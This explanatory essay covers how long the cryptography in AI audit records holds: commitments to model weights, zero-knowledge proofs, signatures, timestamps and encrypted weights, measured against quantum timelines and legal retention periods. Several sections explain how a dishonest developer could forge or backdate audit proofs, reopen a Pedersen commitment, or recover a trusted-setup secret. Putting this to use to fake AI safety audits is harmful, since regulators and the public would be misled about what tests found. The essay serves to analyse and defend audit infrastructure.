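# How long the cryptography behind AI audit records will hold

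## What is a cryptographic audit record of an AI model, and what does it assume?

A cryptographic audit record is the set of files that an audit of an AI model produces: commitments, proofs, signatures, timestamps and, in some designs, an encrypted copy of the model. It lets people who never saw the model check what the audit found, possibly years later. Nearly all of the record depends on hardness assumptions, which are beliefs that no feasible computation can solve a particular mathematical problem. If someone does solve the problem, the files that rely on it no longer prove or protect what they used to, even though the files themselves are unchanged.

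*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit of a leading AI developer as rigorous third-party evaluation of its systems and practices, and verification of its safety and security claims, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The model's weights are the most closely guarded part of that information.

### Why developers withhold the weights

Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. RAND (2024), a research organisation that studied how to protect them, put the size of frontier models' weights in the range of terabytes. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network, which is harder to keep secret) and the computing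 power to run it, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments.

Outside evaluators therefore tend to get black-box access, which means they can only send queries and read the answers. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that deeper access would catch dangerous capabilities that queries miss, but would also create more opportunities for theft. They name zero-knowledge proofs as one possible solution, which would let a developer prove a fact about the weights without handing them over.

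### The running example

Suppose a developer has trained a model with weights W and wants to show that the model refuses at least 970 of the 1,000 dangerous requests in a published test. The developer does this in three steps.

1. **Commit.** The developer picks a random string r and computes C = H(r, W), where H is the hash function SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 32-byte digest. The developer publishes C and keeps r and W.
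2. **Prove.** The developer runs the model on the test and generates a proof π of this statement: "I know r and W such that H(r, W) = C, and the model with weights W refuses at least 970 of the 1,000 requests."
3. **Sign and timestamp.** The developer signs the bundle of C, π, the test and the score. A timestamping service adds the date and its own signature.

Anyone can check the bundle afterwards without the developer's help. The proof is a SNARK, a short, quickly checked proof that a long computation was done correctly. Making one is slow. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), proving a single training step of an image classifier on one image took between 47 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

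In a second variant, the developer encrypts W and gives the ciphertext to a third party. The encryption is homomorphic, so the third party can run tests on the model without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and the developer decrypts it with the key. This variant only protects the weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison that lists homomorphic encryption as offering no verification. Unless the two parties add a proof, the third party has to trust the developer to report the decrypted score honestly. The third party also keeps a copy of the ciphertext after the audit.

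The first variant follows a design that South, Camuto and colleagues built for small models in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). In that design, users can later challenge the developer to prove that a given answer came from the model behind the published hash. The example is idealised for today's large models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes such proofs as computationally prohibitive at tens of billions of parameters. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues ran a pilot on a proprietary Google model using secure hardware, which requires trust in the chip's manufacturer.

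### Binding, hiding, soundness and zero-knowledge

*Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2008) compares a commitment to a locked box. Once the developer hands over the box, nobody can change what is inside, and nobody else can see it until the developer provides the key. The first property is called binding, and it means the developer cannot open C to any weights other than W. The second is called hiding, and it means C does not reveal W.

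The random string r makes the commitment hiding. If C were just H(W), anyone could test a guess at the weights by hashing it and comparing the result with C. Blindly guessing terabytes of numbers would be hopeless, but the test would work for someone who already had a likely candidate. It would immediately expose a developer who had secretly relabelled a public model, and it would let anyone with a leaked file confirm that the file was genuine.

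A proof system is sound if nobody can make the checker accept a proof of a false statement. The running example needs more than this, because a proof that "some weights with digest C pass the test" would be almost useless. SHA-256 maps an enormous number of files to each digest, and some of the files that map to C almost certainly encode a model with a perfect score. The proof must show that the developer *has* such a file. Cryptographers therefore ask for knowledge soundness, which means that anyone who can produce an accepted proof could also compute the r and W it refers to.

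Zero-knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of its statement. The formal test is whether someone without the secret could have produced an equally convincing transcript of the exchange. Damgård and Nielsen illustrate this with two networks, A and B. The prover claims that they are the same network with the nodes relabelled, and knows the relabelling. In each round, the prover publishes a freshly shuffled copy, the checker tosses a coin to pick A or B, and the prover must show how the copy matches the chosen network. If the claim is false, no copy matches both networks, so a cheat survives each round with probability at most one half, and 128 rounds with probability at most 2^-128, regardless of the cheat's computing power. But anyone can fake a transcript without knowing the relabelling by guessing the coin toss first, shuffling the matching network, and discarding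 the rounds where the guess was wrong. The faked transcripts have exactly the same distribution as real ones, so a real one cannot reveal the relabelling.

This also means that a recording of the conversation convinces only the person who tossed the coins. A regulator who receives it five years later cannot tell it from a fake. An audit record therefore needs a proof that people who took no part in the conversation can check. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) describes the usual method, the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, in which the prover replaces the checker's coin tosses with the output of a hash function applied to the prover's own messages. A cheat who previously had one try, with a tiny chance of success, can now try new shuffles in private until the hash yields 128 convenient coins. This takes about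 2^128 attempts, so the proof's security now depends on how much computation the cheat can do.

That is the difference between unconditional and computational security. An unconditional guarantee holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power, except perhaps with negligible probability. A computational guarantee rests on a hardness assumption. Damgård and Nielsen reserve "proof" for systems with unconditional soundness and call the others "arguments", as in SNARK ("succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge"). Both are commonly called proofs, but the short ones in an audit record are sound only against provers with limited computing power.

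### Why no commitment is unconditionally hiding and binding

It would be convenient to have both properties of a commitment hold forever. They cannot, and the argument is short.

No commitment can be both binding and hiding against someone with unlimited computing time. Suppose a developer commits to the bit 0 by publishing C. If some random string would open C to 1, the developer could search for that string and switch the bit, so binding fails. If no such string exists, an onlooker could try every string, find that none opens C to 1, and conclude that the bit is 0, so hiding fails.

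Damgård and Nielsen note that the reasoning applies to every protocol in which two parties exchange digital messages, because each party sees everything the other sends. Noisy channels or more participants can get around it, but quantum communication alone cannot.

A one-terabyte file of model weights has 8 trillion bits, so there are 2^8,000,000,000,000 possible files but only 2^256 digests. Different files must therefore share a digest, so a short commitment to a long file can never be unconditionally binding. An unconditionally binding commitment would have to be at least as long as the weights, and would in effect be a published encryption of them.

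The same trade-off applies to proofs. Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues (2009), in *Statistically Hiding Commitments and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Any One-Way Function*, explain that when a proof is built from commitments in the classic way, hiding makes the proof zero-knowledge and binding makes it sound. Proofs of special statements, such as the one about the two networks, can have both properties unconditionally. For statements as general as "this model reached this score", a theorem of Lance Fortnow makes such proofs very unlikely, because their existence would cause a collapse in the hierarchy of complexity classes that many complexity theorists believe is impossible. Designers of proofs for these general statements therefore have to choose whether zero-knowledge or soundness gets the stronger guarantee.

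### Bits of security

Cryptographers measure a computational guarantee in bits. A scheme has s bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^s operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. The usual target is 128 bits, or about 3.4 × 10^38 operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need about 11 trillion years to complete them, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

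The number describes the best known attack, so a better attack would lower it immediately. It also depends on whether the attacker has an ordinary or a quantum computer. The December 2025 draft of *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, rates both 256-bit elliptic curves and collisions in SHA-256 at 128 bits against ordinary computers. But the draft warns that advances in cryptanalysis and the prospect of quantum computers have called the use of a single number into question. For newer schemes, NIST instead uses five categories, each based on the computing resources needed to break a reference cipher or hash function by classical or quantum means. SHA-256 defines the second category, and elliptic curves fall below the first.

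### Three families of hard problem

Nobody has proved that any of the problems below is hard. Haitner and colleagues point out that such a proof would also have to establish P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method of finding them. Cryptographers have only a record of failed attacks, which differs across the three families.

**Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves.** An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Starting from a fixed point G, anyone can compute kG, which is G added to itself k times, in a few hundred steps by repeated doubling, even if k has 77 digits. Finding k from kG is the discrete logarithm problem, and on a well-chosen 256-bit curve the best known classical method takes about 2^128 steps. Common digital signatures use k as the private key and kG as the public one. Pairing-based SNARKs,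 a widely used and very compact kind of proof, also depend on this problem being hard, as does the Pedersen commitment, which fixes a number m as C = mG + rJ, where J is a second point and r is random. For every possible m there is exactly one r that gives C, so hiding is unconditional. Binding depends on the discrete logarithm problem, because two different openings (m, r) and (m′, r′) of the same C give J = ((m − m′)/(r′ − r))G, which reveals the discrete logarithm of J. Anyone who could compute such logarithms, as a large quantum computer could, would be able to open C to any number, but still could not tell which number the developer had chosen. Regenscheid (2026) presents NIST's proposed timetable, which deprecates elliptic-curve signatures after 2030 and disallows them after 2035.

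**Hash collisions.** A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same digest. The count of files and digests above shows that many collisions exist, so the assumption is only that nobody can find one. For SHA-256, the generic attack is to hash about 2^128 inputs and look for a match. That many inputs form roughly 2^255 pairs, each with a 2^-256 chance of matching, so a match becomes likely. A dishonest developer would need one file that passes the test and another to deploy, both with the same digest, and could prepare them before publishing C. Finding a second file to match a digest that is already fixed is much harder and takes about 2^256 attempts. Hash-based proofs such as STARKs use no cryptography other than a hash function, and neither does SLH-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST has standardised.

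A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of floor tiles, but in hundreds of dimensions. A set of arrows describes the lattice, because whole-number combinations of them reach every point. Finding the grid point closest to a given location is easy with short, nearly perpendicular arrows. Long, nearly parallel arrows can describe the same grid, but given only those, no known method finds the closest point in reasonable time, even on a quantum computer. Lattice-based encryption uses this difficulty by adding a small random error to the data that only the holder of the secret key can remove. Practical homomorphic encryption is lattice-based and usually relies on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving noisy linear equations. NIST's draft also lists two lattice schemes as quantum-resistant, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

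The table shows what each part of the running example guarantees and which family it relies on. Where the developer can choose the scheme, the family depends on that choice.

| Part of the example | Guarantee | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment C = H(r, W) | Binding: the developer cannot substitute other weights | Hash collisions |
| Commitment C = H(r, W) | Hiding: C does not reveal W | The same hash function, through the difficulty of inverting it |
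| Proof π, pairing-based | Soundness: no accepted proof of a false score | Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves |
| Proof π, hash-based | Soundness: no accepted proof of a false score | Hash collisions |
| Proof π, either kind | Zero-knowledge: π reveals only that the statement is true | No assumption in some systems, a computational one in others |
| Developer's signature | Nobody else can sign in the developer's name | Discrete logarithms (elliptic-curve signatures), lattices (ML-DSA) or hash functions (SLH-DSA) |
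| Timestamp | The bundle existed on the stated date | Hash collisions, plus the family behind the timestamping service's signature |
| Encrypted weights (second variant) | Secrecy of W from the third party | Lattice problems |

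## Which guarantees must outlast the audit, and for how many years?

The guarantees in an audit record have to last for different lengths of time. The weights have to stay secret until a leak would no longer hurt anyone, which may take decades. Soundness has to hold until the last person has checked the proof, unless good evidence shows that the proof existed before its cryptography failed. In that case, the proof system only needs to have been sound in the year of the audit.

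### Why a later break exposes secrets but cannot change facts

In the second variant of the running example, a third party holds an encrypted copy of the weights W. The ciphertext and the public key together determine W, so only the amount of computation required stops the holder from recovering W. The developer cannot recall or re-encrypt a copy that the third party has stored. If someone finds a feasible attack in 2035, it will work on every copy made since 2026.

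An attacker can store ciphertexts today and wait until they can be decrypted, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a White House executive order of 22 June, gives this strategy as one reason to replace current encryption. The US National Security Agency went further on 2 December, saying that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" (NSA, 2026). These warnings mostly concern attackers who record network traffic. An audit makes harvesting easier because the developer hands the file to the third party. Even if the third party is honest, a thief could copy its disks once, keep the few terabytes on one ordinary hard drive, and wait as long as necessary.

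A proof is different. Suppose the proof π in the running example is a pairing-based SNARK, and someone breaks elliptic-curve cryptography in 2032. The argument for still believing the result is as follows.

1. Whether the model with weights W refused at least 970 of the 1,000 requests is a fact about W and the test. No later discovery changes it.
2. In 2026 nobody could produce an accepted proof without knowing an r and W that made the statement true.
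3. The proof π existed in 2026, and the checking program accepts it.
4. So the developer did have such weights, and the result stands after 2032.

Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* draws the same distinction for the internet as a whole. Store-now-decrypt-later attacks threaten encryption today, whereas signatures only need to be replaced before a large enough quantum computer exists. Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries and protects web traffic, adds that if quantum computers are far from breaking current signatures, quantum-resistant ones bring "only effort" and no benefit.

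That advice suits a login, where a computer checks a signature within a second and never uses it again. An audit record is more like a device's signed firmware, because verifiers must keep accepting its signature for years, and someone may become able to forge it in that time. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) treats firmware signatures as more urgent than others, because manufacturers often cannot update the code that checks them, and the choice of algorithm lasts as long as the device.

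The second step of the argument is also hard to establish, because "nobody" includes people who keep their abilities secret. Cloudflare quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who warned at the end of 2025 that researchers would at some point stop publishing estimates of what an attack requires. It adds that the owner of a fast quantum computer might use it only to read harvested data, to avoid detection. Forgery may therefore become possible before a break is publicly known. This matters a great deal for a proof made a few months before the announcement, but hardly at all for one made in 2026 if the break comes in 2040.

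### Four cases that test the argument

**A court first checks the proof in 2040.** The checking program accepts π, as it would have done in 2026. But since 2032 anyone with the right machine has been able to make an accepted proof of a false score, and nothing in the file itself tells the court when somebody made it. Bayes' rule shows how much the proof is still worth:

odds after seeing the proof = odds before × P(accepted proof if the claim is true) / P(accepted proof if the claim is false)

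The likelihood ratio is the probability that an honest developer could show an accepted proof, divided by the probability that a dishonest one could. If an honest developer always could, the numerator is 1. Before the cryptography is broken, the denominator is practically zero, so an accepted proof settles the matter. After the break, a dishonest developer can always produce a proof too, so the ratio is 1 and the court learns nothing from the proof alone. If the court also has evidence of the file's date, and a cheat would have had only a 1% chance of passing off a later forgery as a file from 2026, the ratio is 100, and the proof is only as convincing as the evidence of its age.

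**Someone backdates a forged proof.** The most likely forger is the developer, who already holds the key that signs the bundle and needs to fake only the proof and the date. If the timestamping service used an elliptic-curve signature, the quantum computer used to forge the proof can also recover the service's private key, which lets the developer sign a timestamp with any date.

A genuine date on the commitment does not prevent the developer from forging a proof later. Suppose a newspaper printed the commitment C in 2026, the model behind it actually refused only 900 requests, and the developer never made a proof. In 2033 the developer forges a proof π that the weights behind C refused 970. The commitment and its date are authentic, but the score is false. The timestamp must therefore cover π as well, and it must survive the break itself, which careful timestamping can achieve. Without a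 timestamp on π, an honest developer suffers too, because a real proof from 2026 looks just like a forgery from 2033.

**The developer opens an old commitment to different weights.** The date does not help here. Suppose a model causes harm in 2033, and the victim suspects that the developer deployed a different model from the audited one. The court orders the developer to open C and compares the contents with the deployed weights. If the developer can open C to the deployed weights, they will match, and the old proof, which was true of the audited model, will seem to apply to a model that nobody tested.

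With a Pedersen commitment C = mG + rJ, a quantum computer can easily find the number t for which J = tG. The developer can then open C to any m′ by using r′ = r + (m − m′)/t. For example, on a toy curve with 101 points and t = 7, the opening m = 20, r = 5 gives C = (20 + 35)G = 55G. To switch to m′ = 90, the developer computes r′ = 5 − 70/7 = −5, which is 96 modulo 101. The new opening gives the same C, because 90 + 7 × 96 = 762, which is 55 modulo 101. Binding must therefore last until the final opening, even if C has a reliable timestamp. The SHA-256 commitment in the running example is harder to reopen this way, because a developer who committed honestly would have to find a second file for a fixed digest, which is much harder than finding a collision.

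**The verifier of 2026 kept no record of the check.** A regulator ran the checking program, was satisfied, and deleted everything. The regulator's belief was justified then and still is, but anyone else must now take the regulator's word for it, which the cryptography was supposed to make unnecessary.

A regulator that has kept a copy of the proof π and good evidence of its date has little need for a record of the check, because checking is a fixed computation that gives the same answer in any year. Someone can run the first check in 2040 and rely on the fact that nobody could forge such a proof in 2026. The proof must have been made before the break, but it need not have been checked by then, although the argument is usually stated as if both were required.

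If π is lost as well, a developer that has kept r and W can prove the same statement about the same C again, using a proof system that is still sound. This works as long as C remains binding, but the developer must store terabytes of obsolete weights.

Soundness matters only at checking time if the check happens promptly and nobody needs to be convinced later. For a record that strangers may consult, soundness has to last through the final check or until dated evidence replaces it, and binding has to last through the last time a commitment is opened.

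### How long must the weights stay secret?

Model weights lose commercial value quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and in July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version did about as well on common benchmarks. A thief who decrypted GPT-4's weights after that would have gained little by running them, because a comparable model was free to download. Weights can also reveal something about how a developer trains its models, which may interest a rival for longer, but two or three years seems a fair estimate of how long they need to stay secret for commercial reasons alone.

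Leaked weights can also do longer-lasting harm by exposing personal information. Language models memorise some passages of their training text word for word, including text about people, and anyone who holds the weights can search for these passages without filters or query limits. A diagnosis, unlike a phone number, stays relevant for life, and someone aged 20 in 2026 may live until the 2080s. If the passages came from public web pages that are still online, the leak adds little. If the developer trained on private conversations or medical records, the weights may need protection for sixty years.

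It is harder to say how long a model's dangerous capabilities will stay dangerous. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, includes expert-level help from a model in making biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons among its catastrophic risks, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A model's refusals to give such help offer little protection once its weights are stolen, because the thief can train them away. An old model's help with a pathogen also does not become less useful because a newer model is better at programming.

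How much the leak helps an attacker may change over time. If openly available models can soon give the same help, secrecy will have delayed attackers by a year or two, perhaps long enough to prepare defences. If developers and governments keep models with that ability off the internet, the old weights will remain valuable to an attacker for as long as that policy succeeds, and encrypted copies must stay secure for that much longer.

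Attackers can also use the leaked model to develop attacks on its successors. Someone with the weights can calculate which small changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer, whereas an outsider has to guess. Some of these prompts also work on other models, and a successor trained on similar data, or built by further training the same weights, is likely to be vulnerable. This risk probably fades over a few generations of models, or about three to five years, unless developers reuse the same base for longer.

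Ten years is a reasonable planning figure for a frontier model with little private data in its training set. That comfortably covers the time when the model has commercial value or could help someone attack its successors, and it gives society some time to adapt to the model's capabilities. It is too short for sensitive personal data, for which several decades would be prudent. Governments already plan on that scale. In its 2024 guidance, the NSA assumes that some data will need protection for decades after the systems that handled it are retired.

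### How long may someone need to check the record?

The law sets an uneven minimum for how long these guarantees must last. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose how far third-party evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must then keep the unredacted information for five years. For a report published in December 2026, that means until about the end of 2031.

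An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047 (the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*), would have made developers keep an unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was available, plus five years. A developer whose model was available for three years would have had to keep the protocol for eight. The governor vetoed the bill, but New York's legislature used the same formula in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, and extended it to test results.

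The European Union's periods are longer. Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a developer outside the EU that offers a general-purpose model there must appoint a representative, who keeps the technical documentation available for ten years after the model enters the market. For the most capable models, this documentation includes evaluation results. Article 18 sets the same ten years for providers of high-risk AI systems. Documents for a model that enters the European market in December 2026 would have to remain available until December 2036.

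These laws require a company to keep files, but not to ensure that the files remain convincing as evidence. A developer that still has π in 2036, four years after anyone could have forged it, has met its duty to keep it, even though π no longer proves anything by itself.

Liability can last longer under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product entered the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. For a product released in December 2026, a claim filed in the tenth year could easily still be in court in 2040, and the longer limit runs to 2051. The developer might then want to show what its tests had found, and the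 claimant might want to show that the developer deployed a different system from the one it tested.

Ten years is therefore a sensible minimum for a record in Europe, and 25 years is a cautious figure. The checking lifetime could be a few weeks for an audit meant only to inform a decision about releasing a model next month.

### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, gave an early overview of the risk and of the steps needed to prepare. The rule of thumb that now bears his name compares three lengths of time:

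- x, the number of years for which the data must stay secure;
- y, the number of years needed to move to new cryptography;
- z, the number of years until someone can break the old cryptography.

If x + y > z, an attacker can read some files while they still need to be secret. During the y years of migration, people go on encrypting new files with the old scheme. The last such file must stay secret until x + y years from now, but an attacker can read it after z years. A file that already exists must stay secret for at most x more years, so it is at risk only if x > z.

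Mosca (2017) separately warns in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk* that if y > z, the old cryptography will be broken while systems still depend on it, and those systems will fail with "no quick fix".

The value of z is the least certain of the three. For elliptic curves, Cloudflare treats 2029 or 2030 as a serious possibility, while typical forecasts used to be 2035 or later. In its 2024 guidance, the NSA says it does not know the date and that experts disagree significantly. For homomorphic encryption, z depends on mathematical discoveries about lattices, and nobody can predict when those will come. The table counts from December 2026 and assumes a three-year migration. It sets z to 4 years for elliptic curves, and to 8 and 15 years as arbitrary examples for lattices.

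| File | x | y | z | File made today | Last file made during migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphically encrypted weights, late break | 10 | 3 | 15 | Safe, 5 years to spare | Safe, 2 years to spare |
| Homomorphically encrypted weights, earlier break | 10 | 3 | 8 | Readable 2 years too soon | Readable 5 years too soon |
| Weights sent over a link that relies on elliptic curves | 10 | 3 | 4 | Readable 6 years too soon | Readable 9 years too soon |
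| Pairing-based proof with no reliable date | 10 | 3 | 4 | Forgeable 6 years too soon | Forgeable 9 years too soon |
| Pairing-based proof with a date that survives the break | 0 | 3 | 4 | Sound when made | Sound when made, 1 year to spare |

The third row shows that homomorphic encryption protects only the file it covers. Suppose the developer also sends an ordinary backup of W between two data centres, over a link that uses elliptic curves for key agreement. An eavesdropper can store that traffic and read W if the key agreement is later broken, without breaking the lattice-based homomorphic encryption.

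For a proof, x is the checking lifetime. If the proof is reliably dated, x falls to zero, because the proof only has to be sound when the developer makes it. The remaining condition is y < z, Mosca's second warning, which means that the developer must stop issuing pairing-based proofs before anyone can forge them.

Until the break, the developer can still repair the old proofs in its archive, either by dating them properly or by proving the same statements again with a stronger system. If that takes two years and the break is four years away, the whole archive is safe, whether the proofs have to last ten years or fifty. The developer has no similar repair for ciphertexts that other people hold, because re-encrypting its own copy leaves theirs unchanged.

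A single value of z can also be falsely reassuring. A 3% chance of a break in each year would add up to 33% over the 13 years in the first row and 84% over the sixty years that some personal data may require, yet most people would call a scheme with that yearly risk safe for now. For encrypted weights, the relevant figure is the chance of a break at any time in the whole period, and the most likely date of a break is a poor guide to it.

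### The official migration deadlines

In 2026, governments and large companies brought forward their deadlines for moving to quantum-resistant cryptography. The older plan, which NIST still lists as a proposal, would have disallowed elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes a U.S. executive order as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but the order gives signatures until 2031.

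| Who | What has to change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems, under CNSA 2.0 | New acquisitions must support quantum-resistant algorithms | 1 January 2027 |
| Google | Its migration to quantum-resistant cryptography | 2029 |
| Cloudflare | All its products, including authentication | 2029 |
| US federal agencies, under the White House order | Key establishment in high-value and high-impact systems | 31 December 2030 |
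| US federal contractors, under a rule still to come | Compliance with NIST's standards, including the quantum-resistant ones | 31 December 2030 |
| US national security systems, under CNSA 2.0 | Removal of equipment that cannot support the new algorithms | 31 December 2030 |
| US federal agencies, under the White House order | Digital signatures in high-value and high-impact systems | 31 December 2031 |
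| US national security systems, under CNSA 2.0 | Use of the new algorithms becomes mandatory | 31 December 2031 |

CNSA 2.0 is the NSA's list of approved algorithms for systems that handle classified or military information. Stern (2026) presented the same dates in March. The NSA has since urged operators to move faster, after Anthropic disclosed attacks that weaken the two main lattice standards but do not break them in practice. The order gives officials until 19 December 2026 to propose the contractor rule, which may apply to AI developers that sell to the US government.

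The order puts encryption a year ahead of signatures, which makes sense if harvested ciphertexts are the more urgent danger. Google recently switched to putting authentication first. Cloudflare thinks this means Google fears a break as early as 2030, because forged logins become the greater danger once a quantum computer that can break current cryptography is close. A developer whose encrypted weights are held by outsiders has reason to worry about both dangers, because an old ciphertext and a current signing key can become breakable in the same year.

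None of these deadlines settles what to do with an audit record. The White House order sets dates for key establishment and digital signatures, which don't include SNARKs, so a company could meet every date in the table and still issue pairing-based proofs in 2032. CNSA 2.0 includes no proof system, and the NSA's guidance lists homomorphic encryption among the technologies with no generally approved solution. CNSA 2.0 also requires SHA-384 or SHA-512 for hashing, so the SHA-256 commitment in the running example would not comply in a national security system.

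## How would a quantum computer let someone forge a pairing-based audit proof?

A quantum computer could work out the secret numbers behind the public parameters of a pairing-based proof system. Anyone with the right number can then use a laptop to produce accepted proofs of false statements, without owning a model. This directly threatens AI audits because six recent systems for proving facts about hidden models all depend on discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, with or without pairings.

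### Six proof systems for AI models

ZKAudit, the system built by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, can prove training steps and also the result of any function an auditor wants to run on the hidden weights and training data, such as a search for copyrighted images. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes ZKMLOps, a framework that fits such proofs into a company's routine for building and releasing models. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, which proves robustness, meaning that no small change to a given input can alter how the model classifies it.

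The other three systems handle language models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proves that a given answer came from the committed weights. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) does this one layer at a time and links the layers' proofs with a chain of hashes. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the running example. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer cannot tune the model to the test. The developer then proves the model's score on those texts.

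| System | What a proof shows | Largest model | What soundness rests on | Trusted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | Training steps, and the result of an audit function | 3.5 million parameters | Discrete logarithms, with pairings (KZG) or without (inner-product arguments) | Only with KZG |
| ZKMLOps | The approved model produced this output from approved input | 3.5 million parameters | Discrete logarithms with pairings (KZG or Groth16, on the BN254 curve) | Yes |
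| PANDA | Small changes to an input cannot change its classification | 2.9 million parameters | Discrete logarithms without pairings (Hyrax, on BN254) | No |
| zkLLM | An answer came from the committed model | 13 billion parameters | Discrete logarithms without pairings (Hyrax) | No |
| NanoZK | Each layer of the committed model ran correctly | Single blocks of width 128; GPT-2 size by projection only | Discrete logarithms without pairings (inner-product arguments) | No |
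| zkLLMPoT | The committed model's score on texts the auditor chose | 13 billion parameters, by adding up timings of separate operations | Discrete logarithms without pairings (Hyrax, on the BLS12-381 curve) | No |

Even 13 billion parameters is small for this purpose. One terabyte of weights, at two bytes each, holds 500 billion.

In ZKMLOps, Scaramuzza and colleagues require a written specification for each audit that marks five properties of the chosen proof system with a tick or a cross, so that a reviewer can reassess the choice decades later. Their worked example is a bank proving that its approved model produced a credit-risk score. The bank's proof system gets a cross for post-quantum security because Shor's algorithm breaks KZG on the BN254 curve. They accept the cross because they expect the proof to matter for only five to ten years, which they judge shorter than current projections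 for quantum computers. In return, the bank gets proofs that are smaller and faster to check than hash-based ones. They add that the bank can rerun the audit with a STARK if the projections change.

That was easier to defend before Google and Cloudflare set themselves a 2029 deadline to replace elliptic-curve cryptography. Rerunning the audit is a remedy only if the bank still has the old model and its inputs.

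### Pairings and the trusted setup

On an ordinary elliptic curve, anyone can add hidden numbers but nobody knows how to multiply them. From 3G and 4G it is easy to get 7G, but on a curve of realistic size there is no known way to get from xG and yG to xyG without first finding x or y. A pairing supplies one multiplication. It is a function e that takes a point from one group, generated by G, and a point from a second group, generated by Q, and returns an element of a third group, with

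e(xG, yQ) = e(G, Q)^(xy).

Given 3G, 4Q and 12G, a checker can confirm that 3 × 4 = 12 without finding the numbers, by checking that e(3G, 4Q) and e(12G, Q) are equal. Both are e(G, Q)^12. The output lies in the third group and cannot go back into the pairing, so the pairing allows only one multiplication. Only special curves have a pairing that computers can evaluate quickly, and Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, is not one of them. The usual choices are BLS12-381 and BN254, whose security margin against ordinary computers has also shrunk.

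One multiplication is enough because of how SNARKs encode a computation. The prover turns every step of running the model into polynomials, and the run was correct only if a certain equation between them holds at every point. Two different polynomials of degree one billion can agree at no more than one billion points, out of about 2^254. The checker can therefore test the equation at a single random point τ, and a false equation passes with probability at most about 2^-224.

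The test fails if the prover knows τ in advance, because it is easy to build polynomials that agree at one known point and nowhere else. A trusted setup is therefore needed, in which somebody chooses τ, publishes the points τG, τ²G, τ³G and so on, and then destroys τ. The published points let a prover evaluate polynomials at τ without seeing it. To avoid relying on one person, organisers hold a ceremony in which each participant multiplies the current secret by a private number and then deletes that number. The final τ is the product of all the contributions, and it stays unknown if even one participant was honest. ZKAudit can use the parameters from a ceremony with more than 75 participants.

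A quantum computer could recover τ even if every participant was honest, because τ is the discrete logarithm of τG, which everyone can download. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's quantum computing group and two outside co-authors, calls this an on-setup attack. The attacker needs the quantum computer only once, to recover τ, and can make every later forgery on ordinary hardware. Because τ is only about 32 bytes long, whoever finds it can also sell it or post it online.

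### Forging a Groth16 proof

Groth16, which Jens Groth published in 2016, is among the most compact SNARKs in use. It needs a separate setup for each circuit, which is a fixed list of additions and multiplications. In the running example, the circuit would hash r and W, run a model of a given architecture on the 1,000 requests and count the refusals. The setup uses τ and four other secrets, α, β, γ and δ. The public parameters include the points αG, βQ, γQ and δQ.

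The proof π is just three points, A, B and D. The checker combines the public inputs (the commitment C, the test and the claimed score) into a single point X and accepts if

e(A, B) = e(αG, βQ) · e(X, γQ) · e(D, δQ).

If a, b, x and d are the hidden numbers behind A, B, X and D, this is the equation

ab = αβ + γx + δd,

with all arithmetic modulo the number of points in the group.

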